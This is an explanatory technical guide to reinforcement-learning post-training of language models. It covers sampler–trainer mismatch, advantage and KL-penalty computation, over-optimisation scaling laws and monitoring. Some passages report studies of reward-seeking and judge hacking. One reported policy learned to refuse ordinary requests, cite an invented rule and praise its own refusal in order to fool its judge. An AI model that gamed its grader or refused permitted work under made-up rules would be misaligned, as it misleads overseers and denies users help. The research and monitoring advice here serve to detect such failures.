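In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a collapse in effective sample size reliably predicts noisier updates on maths, reasoning and tool-use tasks. Their method lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and chooses a baseline that minimises the noise. It kept training stable with samples up to 128 steps old. Training with a learned reward may not tolerate the same delay, since Noukhovitch and colleagues saw quality decline under much milder conditions.

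A team can also keep old answers and train on them repeatedly. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* stores answers in a buffer and samples recent or high-reward ones more often. On tasks that included preference tuning, with models of up to 7 billion parameters, it was at least four times as fast as strong baselines, and accuracy stayed high as the delay grew. Favouring high-reward answers is safer with automatic checks than with a learned reward model, because training would keep reusing the answers that the model overrates most.

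### When the sampler and trainer disagree

Even with identical weights, the sampler and the trainer can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token because their software does the arithmetic and rounding differently. The trainer then treats a fresh sample as if it came from another policy. These small differences can build up over a long answer. If the trainer's probability is 1% higher than the sampler's for each of 500 tokens, its probability for the whole answer is about 145 times the sampler's. Random errors partly cancel, so the main danger is a consistent difference in one direction. The same errors enter any KL penalty that uses these probabilities.

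Khatri and colleagues reduced the mismatch by computing the model's final layer at 32-bit precision in both places. In their early recipe, on automatically checked maths, this raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, a bigger gain than either larger batches or longer answers gave in the later experiments. Removing the fix from their final recipe made little difference to the 8B model, probably because other parts of the recipe made it less sensitive to the errors. The fix still helped a larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token.

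The mismatch comes from the arithmetic, so it can also affect training with a learned reward, though the size of the effect could differ. Changes that speed up sampling often make the mismatch worse. Verma, who worked with small-scale runs on verifiable rewards, recommends first checking the KL divergence from the original 16-bit sampler if outputs change after a speed-up.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

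A wide mixture of prompts puts tricks that work on only one kind of prompt at a disadvantage, but it favours any trick that works on all of them. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which the model reasons about how its answer will be graded and acts accordingly.

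Suppose a team can run only 100,000 rollouts. With ten kinds of task, each gets 10,000, and the policy has many chances to learn the best approach to each. With 10,000 kinds, each gets ten, so a skill that helps with only one kind receives almost no reinforcement, while a habit that helps with all of them can be reinforced in every rollout where it appears.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, works out when this leads to reward-seeking. It treats every rollout as either reward-seeking or not, and assumes that both the habit of reward-seeking and the skills behind it transfer between similar tasks. In the model, reward-seeking becomes dominant once training is varied enough, if it gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as direct skill. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety it needs. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that getting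 better at a task directly does not improve the reward-seeking approach. One reader objected that arithmetic also transfers widely without being reward-seeking. Variety should favour useful general skills for the same reason, and the theory alone is not enough to determine which general strategy gains most.

The evidence from real models is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of a model from different stages of training that its grader favoured one behaviour and its users or developers another. Later versions followed the grader's preference more. vigji (2026) ran the same test on Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the effect. Both studies used models trained with verifiable rewards. Testing the prediction requires varying the range of tasks while holding compute fixed, which neither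 study did.

In preference-based training, the most general strategy for a policy may be to learn what the reward model scores highly. If one reward model scores every prompt and overrates flattery, flattery raises the reward on poems, code and medical questions alike. Adding more kinds of prompt would not help, but using different reward models or judges for different kinds might, as long as they don't share the same bias. Narrowing the prompt mixture is a poor alternative because it leaves the policy's behaviour on all other prompts uncontrolled.

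### Warning signs during a run

Falling variety is the hardest sign to interpret. The usual measure is entropy, the average unpredictability of the next token, and it fell in all of Khatri and colleagues' experiments, including the successful ones. Runs with 768 and 2,048 answers per batch had almost the same entropy at each step, yet the larger batch did much better on outside benchmarks. On checkable tasks, a more useful warning is that the model succeeds more often on a single attempt but less often over many attempts. *MS-TTRL* (2026) links this pattern to a narrower set of successful reasoning paths. For open-ended answers, a team can sample 16 answers to the same prompts every few hundred updates and count how many make different points. If entropy collapses and then rises sharply, Verma advises checking the spread of rewards and the length of the answers.

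Truncation gives a clearer signal. At a batch size of 768, runs in which 10–15% of answers hit the length limit typically became unstable and did not recover without intervention. In Khatri and colleagues' stable 8B runs, the truncation rate stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training. Those thresholds come from maths runs, but a steady rise in truncation is a reason to read the answers in any run. Long answers may have become useful, in which case the limit is too low, or the policy may have started producing rambling answers.

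A team can detect a mismatch between sampler and trainer by comparing the probabilities the two assign to the same tokens after copying the weights and before any update. The ratio of the two probabilities should be very close to 1 for every token. If it is not, the cause is the software or numerical precision. If the ratios start near 1 and spread out as updates accumulate, the samples are getting too old, and the team should shorten the permitted delay between sampling and training or lower the learning rate.

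Average training reward can be misleading when prompts are filtered. Removing prompts that the policy has mastered lowers the average even if the policy is improving, and refilling the batch with groups that contain both correct and incorrect responses keeps the pass rate away from 0% and 100% regardless of the policy's ability. Scoring a fixed, unfiltered set of prompts at regular intervals makes different stages of the run comparable.

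## Turning scores into returns

A reward model gives one score for a whole answer, while a policy-gradient update needs an advantage for every token. The code that converts the score into advantages is short, but small choices in it affect how long answers become, which prompts have the most influence, and whether the KL penalty restrains the policy at all.

### From one score to a return for each token

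PPO recipes usually put the score on the last token and a KL penalty on every token. If an answer has $T$ tokens and a score of $S$, the reward for token $t$ is

$$R_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t)} + \begin{cases} S & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{if } t < T, \end{cases}$$

where both probabilities depend on the prompt and the earlier tokens. The token's return adds up its own reward and all later ones:

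$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t} R_k,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A token cannot affect the rewards that came before it, and Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, show that leaving those out does not change the average update.

Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reproduces OpenAI's first preference-training code for language models, gives an example in which the prompt is "usually" and the policy continues with ", he would". Suppose the reward model scores this at 0.4, beta is 0.15 and there is no discounting.

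| Token | Log of policy over reference probability | Reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| , | −0.33 | 0.050 | 0.361 |
| he | −0.04 | 0.006 | 0.311 |
| would | 0.64 | 0.305 | 0.305 |

The policy has made "would" more likely than the reference does, so that token loses 0.095 of the score. The comma earns a small bonus because the policy has made it less likely. (The post's written formula omits the minus sign on the penalty, which would reward drift.)

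Language-model recipes normally set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the first token of a 50-token answer would receive 61% of the final score, and the first token of a 500-token answer only 0.7%. This would favor shorter answers when the score is positive and longer ones when it is negative.

### Baselines and credit within an answer

Methods without a value model subtract a baseline from each answer's score and give every token in the answer the resulting advantage. The baseline is the average score of either all the answers to the prompt or only the other answers. These two baselines are nearly interchangeable. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that leaving an answer out of its own baseline multiplies every advantage by $J/(J-1)$, where $J$ is the number of answers. For scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6, averaging all the answers gives advantages of −2, −1, 0 and 3.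 Leaving each answer out changes them to −2.67, −1.33, 0 and 4.

A baseline $b$ does not bias the update because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[b\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla \pi(y) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities always sum to 1, so adding the same amount to every answer's score has no effect on average. For the same reason, one common way of writing the KL penalty does nothing.

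PPO's value model predicts the return from each point in the answer, which allows different tokens to get different credit. If $V_t$ is the prediction just before token $t$, the surprise at that token is $\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the current and later surprises with fading weights:

$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

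Suppose an answer has three parts, each treated as one token, and receives a score of 0.9 at the end. The value model predicts 0.5 at the start, 0.6 after the first part and 0.2 after the second.

| | Surprise | Advantage, λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 | One baseline of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First part | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Second part | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.27 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Third part | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

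With $\lambda$ at 0, training discourages the second part even though the answer scored well. This is right if the second part was a mistake that the third corrected, but wrong if the value model misjudged the second part. With $\lambda$ at 1, the advantages depend on the final score instead of the value model's later estimates, so they are noisier but not biased by the value model's errors.

The λ parameter in generalized advantage estimation (GAE) is usually set to 0.95, which behaves differently from 1 in long answers. A prediction error 100 tokens later is weighted at only 0.6%, so advantage estimates for the early tokens of a long reply depend almost entirely on the value model's predictions. Most teams therefore initialize the value model carefully. In *Lecture 4* of the 2026 course, Lambert notes that initializing it from the reward model puts its predictions near real rewards. Initializing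 it from the SFT model with a random output layer takes less preparation but makes early training unstable. Some teams first train the value model alone for a while.

### Rescaling and a trap with near ties

GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If two answers score 0.50 and 0.52, the mean is 0.51 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are −1 and +1. Scores of 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which also gives −1 and +1. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation gives ±0.71 for both pairs.) Code often adds a small constant such as 0.0001 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this changes the first pair's advantages only to ±0.99.

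If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the answer that scored 0.52 has only about a 56% chance of being better, yet training gives both pairs equal weight.

Dividing centred scores by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch preserves their relative sizes. If a batch contains only two pairs of responses, with centred scores of ±0.01 and ±0.5, the standard deviation is 0.354 and the advantages become ±0.03 and ±1.41. The near tie then has a fiftieth of the other pair's influence, the same ratio as in the original scores. PPO implementations commonly rescale advantages over a batch in this way to keep the size of updates steady.

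With pass-or-fail rewards, dividing by each group's standard deviation changes how much prompts of different difficulty count. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a difficulty bias. Let $p$ be the policy's pass rate on a prompt. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that without the division, the average update follows the gradient of $p$, so training maximises the mean pass rate. With the division and large groups, it follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, a result that *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) extends to groups of any size. The slope of that function is

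$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

which is 2 at a pass rate of 50%, 4.6 at 95% and 10 at 99%. Gaining one percentage point on a prompt that the policy already passes 99% of the time therefore counts five times as much as gaining one on an even prompt.

Dividing by the standard deviation increases the relative influence of lopsided groups, but evenly split groups still have more influence. In a group with seven passes and one failure, the advantages have a total size of 1.75 without the division and 5.3 with it. In a group split four and four, the totals are 4 and 8. Verma therefore overstates the effect by describing evenly contested prompts as nearly ignored compared with the seven-to-one group. For a learned reward, near ties are the greater concern, because no automatic check confirms that the higher-scoring answer is better.

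### What an early reproduction found

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) is the best record of how such details affect preference training, though it is now mainly of historical interest. The paper reproduces OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, each trained with four random seeds. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9B model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

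Reward whitening, an optional step from OpenAI's older code, subtracts the mean token reward, divides by the standard deviation and adds the mean back. Policies trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries, which GPT-3.5 preferred less often. At matched lengths, policies trained with and without it did about equally well, so the lower preference rate seems to come from the change in length.

The arithmetic suggests a reason. Imagine a 50-token summary with a final score of 2 and no other rewards. The mean token reward is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.28. Whitening turns the final reward of 2 into 7.0, but it also turns every reward of 0 into

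$$\frac{0 - 0.04}{0.28} + 0.04 = -0.10.$$

Each additional token now carries an unintended penalty. If the mean reward were −0.04 with the same spread, each token would instead receive a bonus of 0.10. Dividing by the standard deviation without subtracting the mean would avoid both effects, because a reward of zero would stay zero.

Two of the 1B runs show why the combined reward cannot be used to check the code. They reached KL divergences of around 50 and 85, and their total reward was higher than that of the other runs, even after the penalty. But GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time, and the samples contained sentences with all the spaces removed. The optimiser had increased the reward as intended, but the reward model scored these summaries too highly.

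### Clipping

PPO then limits how much a single batch can change each token's probability. Let $\rho$ be the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability at sampling time. PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

usually with $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 to 0.2. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the advantage is positive, the incentive to raise the probability disappears once $\rho$ passes 1.2. If the advantage is negative, the incentive to lower it disappears once $\rho$ falls below 0.8. A token that has moved the wrong way still gets a full correction.

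The limit is proportional, so it restricts rare tokens most in absolute terms. A token at 50% probability can rise to 60% before clipping applies, while one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. An unusual but useful opening, such as asking the user a question, may therefore become more common only slowly, even if the reward model scores it highly. DAPO sets a looser upper limit for this reason. GSPO, another variant of GRPO, clips one average ratio for the whole answer because the score also applies to the whole answer.

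Lambert suggests tracking the share of tokens that PPO clips. Zero means clipping never acts, which is normal if each batch gets only one update, and more than 50% means the policy is changing too fast. A change in software can change this share. When Hugging Face reproduced OpenAI's code, PyTorch's version of the Adam optimiser made larger early updates than TensorFlow's at the same nominal settings. The clipped share rose from 0.5% to 2.0%, and the approximate KL divergence was six times as large. With the larger of two GPT-2 models, this led to spikes in divergence during training.

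### How averaging can reward length

The last step combines the token terms into one number for the optimiser. Suppose a batch has two answers of 100 tokens and two of 400. The table gives the weight on each token's advantage under three rules.

| Rule | Token in a 100-token answer | Token in a 400-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average within each answer, then over answers | 0.0025 | 0.000625 |
| Average over all tokens in the batch | 0.001 | 0.001 |
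| Divide each answer's total by a fixed 1,000, then average over answers | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |

An answer's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so the correct update also uses a sum. The first rule averages within each answer instead. This looks fair because each answer has the same total weight, but it is equivalent to replacing the advantage $A$ with $A/|y|$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens.

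If two answers both score 0.5 below the baseline, dividing by length gives −0.005 for one with 100 tokens and −0.00125 for one with 400. Training suppresses the short answer four times as strongly, so the policy's poor answers become longer. Among answers above the baseline, training favours short ones. Length growth therefore comes mainly from prompts on which many answers fall below the baseline. Preference training would penalise a padded, mediocre reply only lightly, even if the reward model had no length bias.

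The second and third rules treat tokens in long and short answers alike. However, averaging over the batch makes the update smaller when the batch contains many tokens, while dividing by a fixed number does not.

Liu and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by length or by the group's standard deviation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems with automatically checked answers. Under ordinary GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had begun to level off. Under Dr. GRPO, answers grew less, wrong answers on the test problems were much shorter, and accuracy was about the same. Because both changes were made at once, it's unclear how much of this came from removing the division by length. The result still weakens the common view that longer answers are a sign of better reasoning.

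Liu and colleagues checked the PPO code in five open-source projects and found that all five made the same division, averaging within each answer, although the published formula does not include it. They suspect that the division comes from pretraining, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length. Lambert's teaching code for PPO also averages this way. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* lists seven newer methods, besides Dr. GRPO, that have dropped the division. A team comparing PPO with another algorithm should check that both use the same averaging rule, or it may attribute a difference in answer length to the wrong cause.

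### Answers cut off before the end

A reward model learns to score complete answers, and the score is its output at the end-of-text marker. Its outputs at other positions are untrained. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the outputs over the body of a summary ranged from −7.0 to 0.2, and the output at the end marker was 0.65. Values in the middle were almost always negative in their models. An answer that hits the length limit has no end marker, so its score is undefined and the team has to assign a score.

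OpenAI's early code gave unfinished answers a fixed score of −1, and Huang and colleagues kept this rule. Their final models always learned to end their summaries. But −1 is a penalty only if finished answers score higher, and scores from their 1B reward models ranged from about −5.5 to 8.3 on average across seeds. On a prompt where the policy's finished answers score −3, an unfinished one would have the highest score in its group, so training would make unfinished answers more likely on the prompts the policy handles worst.

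A very low score causes a different problem by shrinking the differences between the other answers' advantages. Suppose three finished answers score 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4. In a group of just these three, GRPO gives them advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. If the group also includes an unfinished answer that scores −1, the finished answers get 0.43, 0.57 and 0.72, and the unfinished one gets −1.72. The update now makes even the weakest finished answer more probable, and it mostly trains the policy to finish rather than to give better answers. One remedy is to compute the mean and standard deviation from the finished answers only and give unfinished ones a separate, moderate negative advantage.

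Another option is to leave unfinished answers out of the update. This avoids inventing a score, but then nothing discourages the policy from running over the limit. DAPO uses a penalty that grows gradually as an answer approaches the limit, which removes the sudden drop but also discourages some long answers that would have finished. A team with a value model can also use its prediction at the cut-off in place of the missing future rewards, as Shen and colleagues describe. This treats the cut as an interruption, which is sensible if the answer was going well, but it does not penalize length.

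Some truncation comes from a mistake made during SFT, before preference training. Many teams pad short sequences with the end-of-sequence token. The SFT code then excludes the real end-of-sequence tokens from the loss along with the padding, so the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues recommend a separate padding token.

### Two estimates of the KL penalty

Nobody can sum over every possible answer to compute the KL divergence exactly, so training estimates it from the sampled tokens. Let $r$ be a token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. The two common estimators are

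$$K_1 = -\log r, \qquad K_3 = r - 1 - \log r.$$

Since $r$ averages 1 over the policy's own samples, the extra $r-1$ in K3 averages zero, so both estimators have the right mean. K3 became popular because it is never negative and usually less noisy.

A correct estimate of the penalty does not guarantee a correct gradient. The average of an estimator $K$ depends on the policy in two ways, through the value of $K$ on each sample and through how often the policy produces that sample. Its gradient therefore has two parts:

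$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[K] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla K\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[K\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big].$$

Code that adds $K$ to the loss and differentiates it computes only the first part, while code that subtracts $\beta K$ from the reward computes only the second.

The smallest possible example has two tokens, to which the policy gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 and the reference 0.25 and 0.75. For the exact answer, write the policy's first probability as $p$. The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to $p$ is

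$$\log\frac{p}{0.25} - \log\frac{1-p}{0.75} = \log 3 = 1.099.$$

The policy computes $p$ from adjustable scores called logits, and the derivative of $p$ with respect to the first token's logit is $p(1-p) = 0.25$. The true gradient is their product, 0.275. The four combinations of estimator and placement give the following.

| | First token | Second token | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
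| $K_1$ | 0.693 | −0.405 | 0.144 |
| $K_3$ | 0.193 | 0.095 | 0.144 |
| $\nabla\log\pi$ | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| K1 in the reward: $K_1\nabla\log\pi$ | 0.347 | 0.203 | **0.275** |
| K1 in the loss: $\nabla\log\pi$ | 0.5 | −0.5 | **0** |
| K3 in the loss: $(1-r)\nabla\log\pi$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | **0.25** |
| K3 in the reward: $K_3\nabla\log\pi$ | 0.097 | −0.047 | **0.025** |

K1 in the reward is exactly right. K1 in the loss has no effect on average, for the same reason that a baseline has none, so it only adds noise. The two K3 rows add up to 0.275, so K3 would be correct if the code put it in both the reward and the loss.

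Putting K3 in the loss gives the gradient of the KL divergence with its two distributions swapped. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that this is an accident. All of K3's restraining effect comes from the $r-1$ term, which was added to reduce noise. Doubling that term would leave the estimate of the divergence correct on average but double the strength of the penalty.

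Swapping the penalty also changes the best policy. In the first three-answer example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the difference is small when beta is 1. The top answer gets 57% with the swapped penalty and 53% with the usual one. When beta is 0.1, the worst answer keeps a probability of 2.5% with the swapped penalty, but only about one in 200 million with the usual one. With a weak swapped penalty, the best policy would therefore still give some of the reference's bad answers.

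K3 in the reward is the dangerous case because it can push the policy away from the reference. Suppose the policy gives the first token a probability of 0.01 and the reference gives it 0.5. The true gradient, −0.045, would raise the policy's probability, as the penalty should. But $r$ is 50 and K3 is 45, so the policy is heavily penalized for sampling that token. The resulting gradient is +0.44, about ten times as large and in the wrong direction, which lowers the token's probability even further.

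In real answers, a token also affects how much later tokens diverge from the reference model. Putting k1 in the reward accounts for this because each token's return includes the penalties on later tokens. Tang and Munos show that the loss versions leave out this effect because they treat each token separately.

### What happened in training

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested all four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 maths problems. They used fresh samples, checked the final answers automatically, and tried four values of beta from 0.05 to 1. With K3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every value. With K1 in the loss, training was often unstable, including at three of the four values for Llama. Training was stable with K1 in the reward and with K3 in the loss.

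Putting K1 in the reward gave better models than putting K3 in the loss. The table shows the first method's relative advantage in accuracy, so a rise from 50% to 53.1% would count as 6.2%. The in-domain tests cover maths, and the out-of-domain tests cover college physics, chemistry and biology.

| Model | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, beta 0.05 | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

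Another experiment supports the gradient-based explanation. With beta at 0.1, using K3 in both the reward and the loss also beat using it in the loss alone, and it did best on the out-of-domain tests.

The size of the advantage is harder to interpret because the comparison fixes beta, not the distance from the reference. Smaller betas gave better scores throughout, and the same beta may not restrain the policy equally under two different penalties. Tang and Munos plotted reward against divergence for K3 in the loss and for a correct gradient, on similar maths training with a beta of only 0.001. The two curves were about the same. They saw a large difference only when they trained an 8B model to imitate a 70B one. The 8B model started far from its target, and K3 in the loss made little progress. So the choice of estimator probably matters little while the policy stays near its reference, and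 more as it moves away.

Shah and colleagues also ran asynchronous training, where none of the four combinations gives the exact gradient. They trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, a number puzzle, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, with beta at 0.005. Training was stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, and unstable with the other two combinations or no penalty. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on maths at level 10, and K1 in the reward again gave the better final model on every test.

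On a code-reasoning task with fresh samples, training without a penalty gave the best result, but that finding is specific to verifiable rewards. The gradients in the table do not depend on where the score comes from, so K1 in the reward is the safer default for a learned reward too, although the gains could be larger or smaller. K1 in the loss would be worse with a learned reward than on maths, because the team would believe it had a safeguard against over-optimisation when it had none.

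### How placement interacts with rescaling

Lambert gives one argument for keeping the penalty in the loss, as GRPO does: it then cannot interfere with the calculation of advantages. But only the ratio of reward to beta matters, so dividing a group's scores by their standard deviation $\sigma$ while leaving the penalty alone changes the effective beta for that prompt to $\beta\sigma$. The penalty is therefore weakest on prompts where the scores are closest together and so least informative. The effective beta is half the nominal value for the pair with scores of 0 and 1, and a hundredth of it for the pair at 0.50 and 0.52.

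Putting the penalty in the reward before the division keeps the ratio of score to penalty the same on every prompt, but the results can still surprise a team that looks only at scores. Suppose beta is 0.05 and the two near-tied answers have scores of 0.50 and 0.52, with log ratios that add up to 3 and 5. Their rewards after the penalty are 0.35 and 0.27. The penalty outweighs the difference in score, and the division then produces advantages of +1 and −1, favouring the answer with the lower score. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation instead limits both effects.

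### Checks for silent mistakes

Most errors in this part of the code raise no warning, and reward may rise anyway. A few cheap tests find many of them.

1. Print the token rewards for two answers of different lengths. The score should sit on each answer's own last token. Lambert describes a common bug that puts it in the last column of the batch instead, where a shorter answer has only filler, so that its score can vanish from the update.

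2. Run the two-token example through the real penalty code and average the gradient over both tokens. Anything other than 0.275 times beta means that the code is applying a different penalty from the one in the formula.

3. Start from a policy that differs from the reference, set every score to zero and train briefly. The divergence should fall. In simulations by Tang and Munos, it rose with K1 in the loss. K3 in the loss passes this test, since its penalty also disappears only at the reference, so the test does not replace the previous one.

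4. Plot answer length separately for answers above and below their baseline. If only the below-baseline answers are getting longer, look at the averaging rule and the score for truncated answers before blaming the reward model.

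## Evaluating the run and the finished model

Training reward cannot reveal over-optimisation, so a team needs independent measurements to decide when to stop training and whether to release the model.

### How quality rises and falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quality changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 90,000 pairs of answers for training smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy against each proxy and scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

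Proxy scores kept rising, while gold scores rose and then fell. The gain in gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ (unrelated to the penalty weight) sets how fast the proxy's errors erode the gain. In the PPO runs, larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and about the same $\alpha$.

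The PPO curve peaks at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. At $c$ times that distance, the policy's gain is $c\,(1-\log c)$ times its peak gain, regardless of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

| KL divergence, relative to the peak | ¼ | ½ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the peak gain kept | 85% | 95% | 100% | 92% | 61% | 0% |

Stopping at half the best divergence loses 5% of the gain, while continuing to four times that divergence loses 39%. A team that is unsure where the peak lies therefore risks less by stopping early.

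PPO needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so the two methods need different KL budgets. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on gold scores as stopping earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. A 6B policy gained less than a 1.2B one but peaked at almost the same divergence. These models are now obsolete, and the gold model labels every pair consistently, so the results don't reflect the mistakes human raters make.

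DPO also over-optimises, even though it skips the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fits DPO and similar methods when quality is measured by GPT-4 win rates. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not remove over-optimisation.

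Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the best divergence depends on the amount of preference data. They used a 70B gold model and trained proxies of 0.6B to 4B on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In a simplified model where true quality follows a bell curve, they prove that the gain cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

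where $\sigma$ is the spread of quality, $K$ the KL budget, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, more divergence cannot raise the limit. Ten times the data therefore supports only about 2.3 more units of divergence. If $p$ is 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the limit by 11%.

The peak gains in their experiments grew with the square root of $\log M$, as the formula predicts. But the experiments selected or reweighted existing samples instead of training a policy. PPO uses more divergence for the same gain, so the figure of 2.3 is a poor basis for a PPO budget.

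### Larger and generative judges

Larger reward models delay the decline in gold scores but don't prevent it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained judges of 1.7B to 14B parameters on its scores. When these judges gave scores without reasoning, most policies eventually received the maximum score from their own judge while their gold scores fell. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and declined later.

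With judges that had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, gold scores kept rising. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that one policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented rule against them and add a note praising the refusal. It did this consistently in more than 100 examples. The gold judge failed to detect the trick even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target it. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a separate benchmark called Arena-Hard.

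*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained policies to write stories, using a 32B model trained on Reddit votes as the gold judge. On a fixed test, smaller judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that gave only a verdict. Yet in seven of eight comparisons, the verdict-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak score from the gold judge. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

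One policy trained against a reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 but ended at 501, below the 542 that a policy reached with the same judge before the judge's specialised training. With a 4B reasoning judge, an 8B policy peaked at about step 130, a 4B policy at about step 320, and smaller policies near the end of the run. Gao and colleagues saw no such effect of policy size, but they measured training by divergence rather than steps. A stopping step found on a small policy may therefore be too late for a larger one.

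*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used maths problems, where a program can check how often the judge is wrong. Training a 0.5B policy against a 3B judge raised the judge's acceptance rate on held-out answers from 57% to 91%, but accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a weaker 1B judge, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%.

Collecting new comparisons between rounds of training reduces over-optimisation. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7B gold model. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but did not disappear, and for most methods the gains diminished after the third round. Training each reward model on the pairs from all rounds worked best. Restarting each round from the SFT model was safest, because policies that continued from an over-optimised one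 often failed to recover.

### Watching a run and deciding when to stop

No single curve is enough to judge a run, because each can look healthy while the policy gets worse.

| Measure | Ordinary pattern | Reason to pause and investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on a fixed set of prompts | Rises, then levels off | Rises while the independent score is flat or falling |
| KL divergence from the SFT model | Grows gradually | Grows with no gain in the independent score |
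| Answer length | Changes for reasons that readers can see | Grows while people prefer the answers no more than before |
| Variety | Falls slowly | Answers to unrelated prompts share an opening or a structure |
| Independent score | Rises, then levels off | Falls over several checkpoints, or suddenly jumps |
| Samples read by people | Better, with familiar faults | New tricks, invented rules or self-praise |

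The table includes a sudden jump because of the invented refusals. Gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster, probably when the policies learned a trick that worked.

The independent scorer should come from a different model family and have different training data. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that errors can carry over even between judges from different families, so people should also read answers at regular intervals. Reading 30 random answers gives a 96% chance of seeing a habit that affects one answer in ten. Reaching a similar chance for a habit that affects one in a hundred requires reading about 300.

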